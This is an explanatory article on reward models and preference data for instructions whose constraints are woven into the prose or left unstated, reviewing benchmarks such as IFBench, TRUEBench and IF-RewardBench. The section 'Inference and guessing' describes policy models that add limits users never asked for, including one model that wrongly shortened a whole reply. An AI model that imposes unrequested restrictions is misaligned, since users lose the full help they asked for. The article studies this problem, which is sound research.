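# Reward models and preference data for instructions with implicit constraints

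## Reward models, preference pairs and constraints

A reward model scores a response to an instruction. It takes in both texts and returns one number, higher for a better response, which developers use to train a language model or to pick among its outputs. Most reward models learn what "better" means from preference pairs. Each pair consists of an instruction and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy model.

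The arrangement comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can answer questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The second step is needed because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

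Parts of a request can be written down, though. People ask for answers of a certain length, in a certain format, for a certain reader, and they may list these conditions, work them into the sentence or leave them unsaid. Each such condition is a constraint. Take a made-up request, "Explain how a heat pump warms a house in winter", with four constraints on the answer:

- C1: it has at most 120 words.
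- C2: it contains the word "refrigerator".
- C3: it has no bulleted lists.
- C4: it suits a ten-year-old.

An answer that breaks an implicit constraint is worse for the user, however well it reads. A reward model is useful for these instructions only if its score falls when an answer breaks a constraint, and the usual way of building a reward model doesn't guarantee that.

### From pairs to a score

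To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small linear layer to its internal representation of the last token (the last word or word fragment of the text). The layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), where x is the instruction and y the response. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first step in collecting the training data, in which labelers see a prompt and two or more responses and say which they prefer.

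The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. It gives each response a strength of exp(r), and the probability that one response beats another is its share of their combined strength. Dividing through by the strength of the chosen response leaves an expression that contains only the difference between the scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

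where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns a probability P of 82% to the labeler's choice. Training minimizes the average of −log P over all pairs, and for this pair the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. A pair's effect on the score difference during training is proportional to 1 − P, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it much more than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which have very little effect.

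The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends on the instruction alone. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning. It can rank a response against another response to the same instruction, but there is no threshold above which a response has met all its constraints.

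Each pair also provides little evidence. If a labeler rejected an answer about heat pumps because it ran over 120 words, the pair records only that the answer lost, not why. The reward model has to learn the reason from many other pairs, and in most of them the two answers differ in several ways.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy model unchanged. The policy model samples n responses to one instruction, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), for example, sampled 32 responses per instruction.

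In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the policy model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Without the penalty, the policy model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

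Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or RL. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalized objective just described and solved it for the reward. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the instruction. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy model gives the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the instruction-only term and leaves a loss on the policy model's own probabilities. Minimizing this loss makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

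DPO still needs a person or a model to select the chosen response, and a reward model is often used for this. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, scored them, and took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. If the scorer fails to detect a broken word limit, the training data will contain that error.

Instead of using a trained scorer, a developer can prompt a general language model, called a judge model, to grade or compare responses. A judge model needs no preference training of its own, and the prompt can ask it to check something specific, such as whether a child would understand the answer. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using one. In constraint assessment, the judge model receives the instruction, a checklist of its constraints and one response, and returns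 a 0 or 1 for each constraint; the average is the response's score. In overall assessment, it scores or compares whole responses without a checklist. General language models can do both, while trained reward models are suited only to overall assessment.

Papers in this field use "reward model" and "judge model" inconsistently. Wen and colleagues count trained reward models among their "judge models", and Peng and colleagues call prompted language models "generative reward models". It is clearer to call a trained scorer a "reward model" and a prompted one a "judge model".

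### Hard and soft constraints

Peng and colleagues divide constraints into hard and soft. Hard constraints concern surface form, such as length or format, and a program can check them. Soft constraints concern meaning or manner, such as style, and checking them takes judgement.

In the heat-pump request, C1, C2 and C3 are hard constraints because a few lines of code can count words, search for "refrigerator" and look for lines that start with a bullet marker. C4 is a soft constraint. A program could measure sentence length, but a ten-year-old might understand an answer with one long sentence and still be confused by short sentences that use the word "condenser".

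Program-checked constraints became a standard test with IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced at Google in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It tests policy models on 541 prompts that contain 25 types of checkable instruction, such as "answer with at most N words" and "do not include these keywords". It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear. If a model must end an email with a set phrase and puts the phrase in bold, a plain text match fails on the asterisks. IFEval therefore reports both a strict and a loose accuracy, and the loose check also accepts a response if it passes after the removal of bold and italic markers, the first line or the last line. The loose check can also accept responses that break a constraint. For example, a 126-word answer to the heat-pump request would pass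 C1 if its first line were a ten-word greeting. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts on the strict measure. By mid-2025, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, reported scores above 80% for models as small as two billion parameters and argued that most models had overfitted to the 25 types.

### How one score hides a broken constraint

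Suppose the policy model writes two answers about the heat pump. The first has 115 words, is a little plain, and meets all four constraints. The second has 140 words and adds a good comparison with the back of a refrigerator and a neat closing line. It meets C2, C3 and C4 but breaks C1. The user who set the limit should get the first answer.

Suppose the richer explanation adds 1.2 points to the reward model's score and the overrun subtracts 0.4. (These numbers are invented, and a real reward model does not score the two separately.) The longer answer then scores 0.8 higher, which gives it a 69% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The two totals don't show that the longer answer broke a constraint, but four separate checks would, because it would pass only three while the other answer passed all four.

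A reward model will probably penalize an answer only slightly for exceeding a word limit. It learns from the differences within its preference pairs, so if few of the instructions set a limit, it gets plenty of evidence that people prefer detail and hardly any that they reject answers for being too long. Telling 115 words from 140 also requires counting, which a program does exactly and a reward model does roughly at best. Best-of-n sampling makes the problem worse, because a single polished but overlong answer among 32 samples can be chosen over every compliant one.

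The documented case is length bias, the tendency of reward models to score long responses highly whether or not they are more helpful. The main evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They fitted reward models to three preference datasets and trained policy models against them with RL, all on the 7-billion-parameter Llama. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long-form answers, RL increased the average response from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain remained. They then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on length, with a set target. The resulting policy model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may also favour length.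 Length accounted for less of the reward gain on a dataset of technical questions, where about half of the gain was unrelated to it.

Reward models can now be biased towards either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). Padding should not change how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one, but it did for all five. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, often scored the shorter incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

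These maths problems set no length limit, so the experiment does not measure whether a reward model enforces one, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a current reward model would favour the 140-word answer. A model that penalises length might well pick the 115-word answer, but for the wrong reason, and the same penalty would make it less reliable on a request for at least 400 words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections, applied across all prompts, weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. C1 requires a score that depends on length only in the way the instruction specifies.

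Surface features other than length can also sway a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. These biases matter for any constraint on format.

### Two benchmarks called IFBench

A direct test for this weakness uses preference pairs in which the chosen response meets every constraint and the rejected one does not. The reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. Peng and colleagues built such a test in February 2025 and named it IFBench. It is unrelated to the IFBench that Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in July 2025 as a successor to IFEval.

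| | Tsinghua IFBench | Ai2 IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Peng and colleagues | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| What it tests | reward models and judge models | policy models |
| Contents | 444 preference pairs | 300 prompts drawing on 58 constraint types |
| Constraints | hard and soft, merged into the prose of the instruction | hard only, added to an existing prompt |
| What the score counts | pairs in which the chosen response wins | constraints that the response meets, as checked by a program |

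Papers call both benchmarks simply "IFBench". Wen and colleagues list "IFBench" in a table of tests for judge models and mean the Tsinghua one, while *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists "IFBench" among tests for models that write responses. Confusing the two leads to misreadings because the same percentage means different things on each. On Tsinghua IFBench, guessing at random between the responses in each pair scores 50%. Ai2 IFBench has no pairs, so when Pyatkin and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, they meant that these models failed the constraints more often than they met them.

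## What makes a constraint implicit

Every constraint in Tsinghua IFBench appears somewhere in its instruction. Peng and colleagues call these constraints implicit because a paraphrase has merged them into the prose. Other researchers use "implicit" for constraints that the request doesn't contain. The difference matters for building preference pairs because a grader must know that a constraint exists before marking a response down for breaking it.

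### Five senses of the word

Papers use "implicit" in at least five senses. Each row of this table shows a different way that one or two of the heat-pump constraints can be implicit.

| Sense | How the request could carry the constraint | What a grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Woven into the prose | "...in a single paragraph that fits in 120 words" (C1, C3) | the request, read closely |
| Inferred from common knowledge | "It's for my daughter's primary-school class" (C4) | the request, and a sense of what any competent reader would expect |
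| Carried over from earlier text | three turns earlier the user wrote "no bulleted lists, please" (C3) | the whole conversation, with any system prompt and examples |
| Reached by a reasoning step | "I have one minute to read it aloud, at 120 words a minute" (C1) | the request and the worked-out result |
| A lasting preference of the user | the user has complained about bulleted lists in past chats (C3) | a profile or history of this user |

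It is easiest to show that a constraint exists when it is woven, because a careful grader can underline the words that state it. Graders may still disagree about what satisfies it. If the user asks for an explanation "that compares it with a refrigerator", one grader may require the word "refrigerator" and another may accept "fridge", but both would agree that the user asked for the comparison.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives an example of a constraint inferred from common knowledge. A restaurant manager asks for a staff rota and notes that some employees observe religious dietary restrictions. The manager doesn't need to add that these employees shouldn't prepare pork. To infer this, the grader needs both the manager's note and general knowledge of such restrictions.

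Sometimes the meaning of one word is enough. Park, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TRUEBench*, describe a user who wants an abbreviation of "Service-agnostic Pipeline for Engineering, Collecting, Training, and Retrieving Everything". One model offered "Universal Pipeline for ECTRE". The answer fails because an abbreviation may use only letters from the original phrase, a condition that the user had no reason to spell out. (The initials spell SPECTRE.)

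In other cases, the user stated the constraint earlier in the conversation. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who pastes in fifty chess games and mentions not being comfortable with algebraic notation, the shorthand in which "Nf3" means a knight's move. Two turns later, the user asks which moves they should have played, without repeating the remark. All four models tested answered in chess notation. A grader who sees only the last message would find nothing wrong with that.

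A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can carry a constraint in the same way. Examples in the prompt can too, but interpreting them takes more judgement. If three sample answers are each about 80 words long and end with a question, the grader has to decide which of those features the user wanted copied.

A constraint can also be implicit because it has to be worked out from what the request states. Qi and colleagues instruct their models to work out the values that a user's own figures imply. In their example, a user sets aside 13% of $500 a month, which is $65 and leaves $435. A plan that spends $450 on everything else breaks a limit that appears nowhere in the conversation. Once the grader has done the calculation or been given the result, there is little room for dispute about whether a response meets the constraint.

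The last sense concerns the particular user. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepPref, a dataset of 3,000 user preferences, each paired with a query. Li and colleagues count "I don't like spicy food" as an explicit preference, whereas a deep implicit preference must be inferred from the user's wider values and unstated goals. In their example, a user who isn't comfortable sharing a real-time location asks for a way to keep family updated. A service that sends a location pin on each arrival technically satisfies the stated preference, but they count it as a failure because the pins build up into a log of the user's movements.

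No grader could know the user's preference from the query alone, so the reward model receives both as text. It still has to infer the reason for the preference. Li and colleagues suggest that the remark about location may express a wish for autonomy as well as privacy, but another person might say the same thing because location sharing drains the phone's battery. A language model wrote the critiques used to train the reward model, so that language model's interpretation of such remarks is used in place of the user's.

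### Sorting criteria by word overlap

Qi and colleagues use a rule that a program can apply to sort grading criteria into explicit and implicit. They use CL-bench Life, a benchmark of 405 tasks in which a model answers questions about someone's chats, logs or documents. Annotators wrote 5,348 criteria, about 13 per task, and Qi and colleagues call each one a rubric.

The program strips stock phrases such as "the response should" from a criterion, then collects up to twelve content words: quoted strings, capitalised names, numbers, and lowercase words of five or more letters. It takes the user's request from the last message only. If at least 60% of the content words occur in that request, the program labels the criterion explicit. Otherwise, it labels the criterion implicit.

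Under the rule, 4,352 of 5,333 criteria (82%) are implicit, excluding 15 criteria with fewer than two content words. Four models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna) answered the tasks directly, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers. The answers met 81.1% of the explicit criteria and 67.4% of the implicit ones.

A close paraphrase can change a criterion's label from explicit to implicit. Suppose the criterion for C1 is "The response should have at most 120 words", and its content words are "120" and "words". If the user wrote "at most 120 words", both occur and the criterion is explicit. If the user wrote "a hundred and twenty words at most", an exact match finds only "words". The overlap falls to 50% and the criterion is labeled implicit, although the user stated the limit directly. Woven constraints are especially likely to be labeled implicit for this reason.

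The opposite error is also possible. For example, the request "Explain how a heat pump warms a house in winter" might have the criterion "The response should say how the pump warms the house when winter air is below freezing". Three of the criterion's five content words ("warms", "house" and "winter") occur in the request. That is exactly 60%, so the criterion counts as explicit, even though the request contains nothing about freezing air.

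The restriction to the last message adds to the implicit total, because the chess player's remark counts as implicit even though the player stated it plainly in an earlier message. Many other criteria check the content of a correct answer and are not constraints in the sense used here. If a user asks who paid for dinner, a criterion that names Maria will share few words with the question, because "Maria" is the answer. The 82% is therefore the share of criteria whose wording is mostly missing from the last message, and the share of constraints that users left unstated is probably much lower. Qi and colleagues describe the rule as a lexical proxy.

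The gap of almost 14 points between the two pass rates also has more than one possible cause. A model may fail to identify a requirement, or it may identify the requirement but fail to find the right fact in a context that averages 19,400 tokens.

Results from QERA, a method proposed by Qi and colleagues, provide some evidence that the rule, though crude, picks out criteria on which better preparation helps. Before answering, the model writes a checklist of requirements and a list of questions about the conversation. It then writes a draft, checks it and repairs it. QERA raised the pass rate on implicit criteria from 67.4% to 74.0%. On explicit criteria, QERA, direct answering and three rival methods all scored between 81.1% and 82.5%.

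Most of that help came from instructions that were the same for every task, though. When the researchers added the stages of QERA one at a time on GPT-6-Luna, the pass rate on implicit criteria rose by 7.4 points in all. The fixed instructions, such as to read everything relevant and include every item that qualifies, accounted for 4.3 of those points. The checklist and questions written for the particular request added 2.1. On this evidence, carelessness explains more of the missed criteria than difficulty in working out what the user meant, at least for this model.

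### Benchmarks with unstated constraints

Park and colleagues, at Samsung Research, included implicit constraints in TRUEBench, a set of 1,329 workplace prompts in 12 languages. Their motivating example is a translation task from an older benchmark, FollowBench. The task asks for a Chinese translation and states two explicit constraints: output only the translation, and translate the numbers too. A translation that left out a sentence would satisfy both. Park and colleagues therefore add the implicit constraints that the response must be in Chinese and must not add, remove or change any meaning.

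Their annotators found many of the implicit constraints by looking at failures. They first wrote prompts based on real use, without a list of constraint types, and broke each prompt into a checklist. Four models then answered every prompt, and OpenAI's o3 graded the answers against the checklists. The annotator added a checklist item when o3 passed an answer that the annotator thought was bad and no existing item covered the fault. They also relaxed or deleted any item so strict that it failed a good answer.

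This keeps the checklists close to mistakes that models make. It also means that annotators could easily miss a constraint that none of the four models broke, and that what counts as a fault depends first on the annotator's own reaction.

A response passes TRUEBench only if it meets every item on its checklist. The best of 31 models, OpenAI's o1, passed 69.07%, and GPT-4o passed 56.43%. These scores are from 2025 and cover older models, so they don't show what current models can do. Park and colleagues also don't report a separate pass rate for implicit items, so it's unclear how many of the failures came from them.

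*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests language models as agents in 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a short request and a list of commands it can issue. Another language model simulates the phone and returns the result of each command. The agent has to look in the phone's settings, calendar or files for the facts that reveal the unstated constraint.

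In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. In stereo, each listener would hear only one of the two channels, so the agent should switch the phone to mono. The phone's audio balance is also set far to the right, which would make one earbud much quieter, so the agent should centre it. Across runs by 11 models, the agent switched on mono audio in 89% of runs but also centred the balance in only 11%.

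GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the criteria in the average scenario, so many of its failures were partial. GPT-5 met every criterion in 44.9% of the scenarios. The margin of error is about 7 points, so GPT-5.2-pro's lead could be due to chance.

The 48.3% figure describes performance on requests selected for difficulty, not how often an agent misses an unstated constraint in ordinary use. A language model drafted each scenario and kept revising it until the agent under test failed or the attempts ran out. After human review, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models date from January 2026 or earlier. The researchers work at Labelbox, which sells training data. They acknowledge that one type of scenario may test knowledge of Apple's software more than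 inference. In it, the phone's language is Swahili, which Live Captions doesn't support, and the agent is expected to choose British English because the phone's region is Kenya.

In its ComplexConstraints benchmark, Surge defines an implicit constraint as a requirement that a competent professional would understand without being told. The benchmark mixes such constraints with conditional, negative and ordinary explicit ones. Its 75 prompts are based on the work of people such as restaurant managers, teachers and film producers, and they have 1,559 grading criteria, or about 21 per prompt. Surge reports that the top models score under 40% when graded by a language model.

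Surge's post doesn't define that score. A small untrained model met 57.9% of the individual criteria on similar prompts, so the score is probably the share of prompts on which a model met every criterion. A model that met each of 21 independent criteria 95% of the time would meet all 21 on 34% of prompts, so a model could score under 40% and still have a low failure rate on each constraint. Surge gives no separate result for the implicit constraints. The same post advertises gains from training on companion data, so Surge has a commercial interest in a benchmark that looks hard and useful.

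### Inference and guessing

One objection to using unstated constraints in preference data is that the reward model may learn to favour restrictions in general if the chosen response in each pair obeys one that nobody stated. A policy model trained against it would then add limits that users never wanted. For example, an engineer who asks how a heat pump works, without mentioning children, might get an explanation written for a ten-year-old.

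Qi and colleagues ran into this problem in their own system. One user asked it to categorise topics and give a "brief 1-2 sentence summary" of each type. While checking and repairing its draft, Grok 4.7 applied the limit to the whole reply. The resulting 759-character reply met 1 of 13 criteria, while a rival method's reply met 12.

They also had to filter the checklists that the models write. Their code deletes date ranges that the user never set, exclusions whose wording doesn't occur in the user's messages, and demands for brevity when no user message mentions length. Without such filters, they argue, a checklist question that the user never implied makes the answer more hedged, narrower or differently formatted.

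The usual reply is that a constraint is not a guess if any competent reader would infer it, and that agreement among annotators can establish this. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts check each scenario independently, partly to make sure that its requirements reflected shared expectations and not the author's habits, and kept only the scenarios that both approved. This is a sensible safeguard, but they don't report how many scenarios failed it. The reviewers also only had to approve proposed requirements, which is easier than coming up with the same ones unprompted.

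Most of the existing agreement figures measure whether graders agree that a response met a criterion someone had already written, not whether they agree that the criterion belonged there. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.1 agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.2% of these verdicts and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 93.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 and 0.71. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report "high agreement" between their grading model and human annotators, also on verdicts, but give no number. Surge reports no agreement figures.

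TRUEBench comes closer to the right test. Three people who had not worked on the dataset judged 150 responses as pass or fail. They saw only the prompts and responses, so they had to decide for themselves what each prompt required. Park and colleagues compared the majority verdict with that of a judge model that used the checklist. Agreement was higher than with three other grading methods, but they call it low in absolute terms and attribute this to prompts that allow very diverse answers. Another explanation is that the three judges did not infer the same constraints as the annotators, and the comparison can't show which explanation is correct.

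Park and colleagues also measured how well a language model could spot faulty checklists. They asked o3 whether each checklist contained an error, an unnecessary item or a missing constraint, and compared its answers with the changes people had made. Its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61. The score fell to 0.50 when they asked only about missing constraints, 0.36 when they asked only about unnecessary items, and 0.18 when they asked only about errors. Asking about missing constraints was therefore the most useful of the three, but o3 was too unreliable to replace the human reviewers.

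A direct test would be to have several annotators independently list the constraints of the same request and measure how much their lists overlap. None of these four projects reports such a test, so the reply is plausible but largely unmeasured.

The objection applies most to two of the five senses, common knowledge and lasting preferences, where the risk of guessing is greatest. For a woven or carried-over constraint, a grader can quote the sentence that states it. For a constraint reached by reasoning, the grader can show the steps.

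QERA's checklist suggests a partial remedy for these. Each requirement must come with the user's words that create it. The pork constraint passes this test because the grader can point to the dietary restrictions. The requirement that a translation into Chinese be in Chinese also passes. C4 fails if the request is only "Explain how a heat pump warms a house in winter", because no word in it suggests a child.

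The remedy doesn't settle a case like the shared location, where the user's words are on record but can be read in several ways. The only sure way to choose between those readings is to ask the user. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let their agents ask, reasoning that many assistants run in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. They treat knowing when to ask as a separate skill. People who build preference pairs can avoid the problem more simply, because they also choose the instructions and can include the words that create each constraint.

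## Writing instructions that carry constraints in their prose

Each item in a preference dataset with constraints embedded in the prose needs an instruction and a matching checklist. If the two don't match, a grader may reject a response that did exactly what the user asked. Methods for writing these instructions differ mainly in whether the instruction or the checklist is written first, and in whether anyone compares them afterwards.

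### The Tsinghua IFBench pipeline

Peng and colleagues started from the constraints. They sampled 500 requests of 5 to 20 words from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations written by volunteers. The heat-pump request, at ten words, would qualify.

GPT-4o did the rest of the writing. For each request, it proposed constraints in five categories:

- content, such as topic focus, depth of detail and limits on scope
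- style, such as tone, sentiment, empathy and humour
- length, which covers word counts and paragraphs but also, oddly, specific opening phrases
- keyword, such as required words, prohibited words and rules about characters
- format, such as JSON or Markdown, division into sections, and punctuation

GPT-4o then picked three to five of these constraints, paraphrased them into one or two sentences and merged the result into the request. Finally, it checked each instruction for contradictions and discarded 56 (11%), leaving 444.

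In the running example, C1 is a length constraint, C2 a keyword constraint and C3 a format constraint. No category covers the audience, so C4 would probably count as style. The merged instruction might read:

> Explain how a heat pump warms a house in winter so a ten-year-old could follow it, without using bullet points. Include the word "refrigerator" and stay within 120 words.

This version keeps all four constraints, but they are harder to spot than in a numbered list. C4 in particular is now part of the task description, where a hurried reader could mistake it for background.

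The same version of GPT-4o proposed the constraints, selected them, paraphrased them, checked the result and later wrote the responses. The instructions therefore reflect the constraints that GPT-4o tends to produce, which may differ from the ones that users set. For *CCR-Bench*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead extracted constraints from public instruction datasets, grouped them, and kept types that are common in practice and that leading models often fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro merged constraints of these types into 80 basic instructions. Experts then reviewed and refined the results, leaving 64 instructions with two to six constraints each. CCR-Bench tests policy models, so it contains no preference pairs, but experts reviewed its instructions, and Peng and colleagues don't report such a review.

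### How a paraphrase goes wrong

The Tsinghua pipeline starts with the constraints and then merges them into a paraphrased instruction, so the paraphrasing can change them. Peng and colleagues don't describe any check that the merged instruction kept every constraint.

The simplest paraphrasing error is to drop a constraint. GPT-4o might turn C2 into a request to compare the heat pump "with something in the kitchen", which omits the word "refrigerator" even though the checklist still requires it. A response that compares the pump with a freezer then does what the user asked but fails the check. If the other response in the pair uses the word "refrigerator", it wins because of a requirement that isn't in the instruction. In 264 of the 444 pairs, the rejected response breaks only one constraint, so if the paraphrase dropped that constraint, the label has no basis.

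A paraphrase can also change a threshold. "At most 120 words" might become "short enough to read aloud in a minute". A brisk reader gets through 150 words in a minute and would accept the 140-word answer from the earlier example, but a parent reading to a child might manage only 100 and would find even the 115-word answer too long. This rewording turns a hard constraint into a soft one, so a program that checks for a maximum of 120 words no longer measures whether an answer complies. Smaller changes matter only near the limit. "Under 120 words" excludes an answer of exactly 120, and "about 120 words" adds a lower limit that C1 never had.

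Merging can also make two compatible constraints conflict. Suppose GPT-4o writes C3 as "no bullet points" and C4 as "give a ten-year-old a list of simple facts", although C4 doesn't require a list. A numbered list would literally satisfy both phrases, so a contradiction filter might let the instruction through. A grader who takes "no bullet points" to mean "write in paragraphs" would then fail every response that contains the requested list.

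The Tsinghua filter checks only for conflicts between constraints. The chosen responses provide a second check for conflicts, because each one passed an automated test of all its constraints, which shows that they can be satisfied together if the test was correct. Neither check would detect a dropped constraint or a changed threshold, since an instruction with either error can still be consistent. Without a reported error rate, it's unclear how many of the 444 instructions have these errors.

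An easy safeguard would be to have a second model list the constraints using only the finished instruction, then compare its list with the original list. A missing item would reveal a dropped constraint, and a different number would reveal a changed threshold.

### Appending constraints

Researchers can avoid paraphrase errors by keeping a constraint's original wording. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on six skills, and 160 of its 1,865 prompts cover precise instruction following. Each of these 160 is a real user's prompt with one constraint appended from the Ai2 IFBench taxonomy, such as "Answer without the letter u". A program checks each constraint, and nobody rewords the constraint after writing the program, so the two still match.

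The disadvantage is that the constraint is unrelated to the request. A rule about the format of variable names makes sense only for a coding question, so Malik and colleagues checked by hand that each constraint was relevant to its prompt. They also removed the strictest rules about words, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because responses that obeyed them were much worse. Even a ban on the letter "u" would prevent an answer to the heat-pump request from using the words "pump" or "house".

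An appended constraint is also easy to find. A reward model that penalizes violations of a rule stated in a separate sentence at the end of a prompt might still fail to penalize them when the same rule appears in a subordinate clause.

Appending several constraints brings back the risk of conflict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, dealt with this in ScaledIF, a benchmark for policy models with up to ten constraints per request. They stripped the original constraints from 538 IFEval prompts and added ten new ones to each, drawn from 26 types that suit almost any request. Their program adds the constraints one at a time:

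1. It picks a constraint type that the set doesn't yet contain.
2. It works out which parameter values would contradict the constraints already in the set.
3. It samples a value that avoids them, or rejects the type and tries another.

If the set requires the word "refrigerator", for example, the program can't also forbid it. If the set requires at least N paragraphs, the program can't impose a word limit below 10N. The 120-word limit in C1 therefore allows a requirement of up to 12 paragraphs, although an explanation of a heat pump would read unnaturally in 12 paragraphs of ten words each.

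Elder and colleagues describe these checks as pairwise, but three constraints can be impossible together even if every pair is possible. For example, a writer can satisfy any two of "at most 120 words", "exactly ten sentences" and "at least 15 words in every sentence", but not all three, because ten sentences of at least 15 words require at least 150 words.

They also distinguish contradictions from soft conflicts, which are pairs of constraints that are difficult but possible to satisfy together. To measure these, they gave a model only two constraints from a set at a time and sampled several responses. The conflict count c_ij for constraints i and j rises with each response that misses at least one of them. For a set of k constraints, the conflict score is:

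score = (1/k) × the sum of c_ij over all ordered pairs

With Llama 3.3 70B, the average score rose from 0.24 for sets of two to 2.03 for sets of ten. The share of constraints the model followed in its initial responses fell from 88% to 66%. Elder and colleagues conclude that growing conflict explains part of the fall.

Most of that rise comes from the formula. A set of k constraints has k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing the total count by k gives k − 1 times the average count per pair. Dividing the reported scores by k − 1 gives between 0.22 and 0.24 for every set size. The average pair is about as difficult in a set of ten as in a set of two, as expected, because the researchers made the smaller sets by deleting constraints at random.

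Comparisons between sets of the same size are better evidence. Sets with higher conflict scores had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.79 for sets of two and −0.37 for sets of ten, measured after the model had revised its responses. This doesn't prove that the constraints conflict, because c_ij also rises when one constraint is difficult on its own. Testing each constraint alone would separate the two explanations. Either way, the score could help someone building preference pairs find sets so difficult that no sampled response is likely to satisfy every constraint.

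### Writing the checklist last

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues wrote the checklist after the instruction. Most of its 842 instructions come from existing benchmarks or real use, but the language model DeepSeek-R1 synthesized 100 of them. To make these, the researchers took easy requests from an online chat service, sampled two to five constraint types for each from a taxonomy of 54, and prompted DeepSeek-R1 to work several matching constraints into the request. DeepSeek-R1 then checked that the result was reasonable, unambiguous and consistent, and people removed the faulty instructions that remained.

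After DeepSeek-R1 had written the instructions, a language model broke each one into a checklist, which annotators corrected by hand. If DeepSeek-R1 had changed "at most 120 words" to "under 100 words", the checklist would also contain "under 100 words". The model can still misread an instruction when it makes the checklist, so the annotators' guidelines list omissions, invented constraints and incorrect paraphrases as errors to look for. One example is a checklist that requires an unordered list where the instruction required an ordered one.

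The prompt to DeepSeek-R1 also specified how to combine the constraints. It used four composition types that Wen and others had defined in an earlier benchmark, ComplexBench:

| Type | How it could apply to the heat-pump request | What the response must do |
|---|---|---|
| Single | "...in at most 120 words" | meet one constraint |
| And | "...in at most 120 words, with no bulleted lists" | meet several constraints at once |
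| Chain | "First explain how a refrigerator moves heat, then explain the heat pump in two sentences" | complete tasks in order, each with its own constraints |
| Selection | "If a heat pump uses a refrigerant, mention a refrigerator; otherwise, mention a radiator" | find the branch that applies and meet its constraints |

The types can also nest, so that one branch of a Selection contains a Chain, for instance.

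Composition affects what belongs on the checklist. In the Selection example, heat pumps do use a refrigerant, so the correct checklist requires a refrigerator and doesn't mention a radiator. A checklist that copied both branches would penalize a correct answer. Composition can also make a hard constraint difficult for a program to check. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of at most eight words each. Counting the words is easy, but the program first has to identify the titles in the response.

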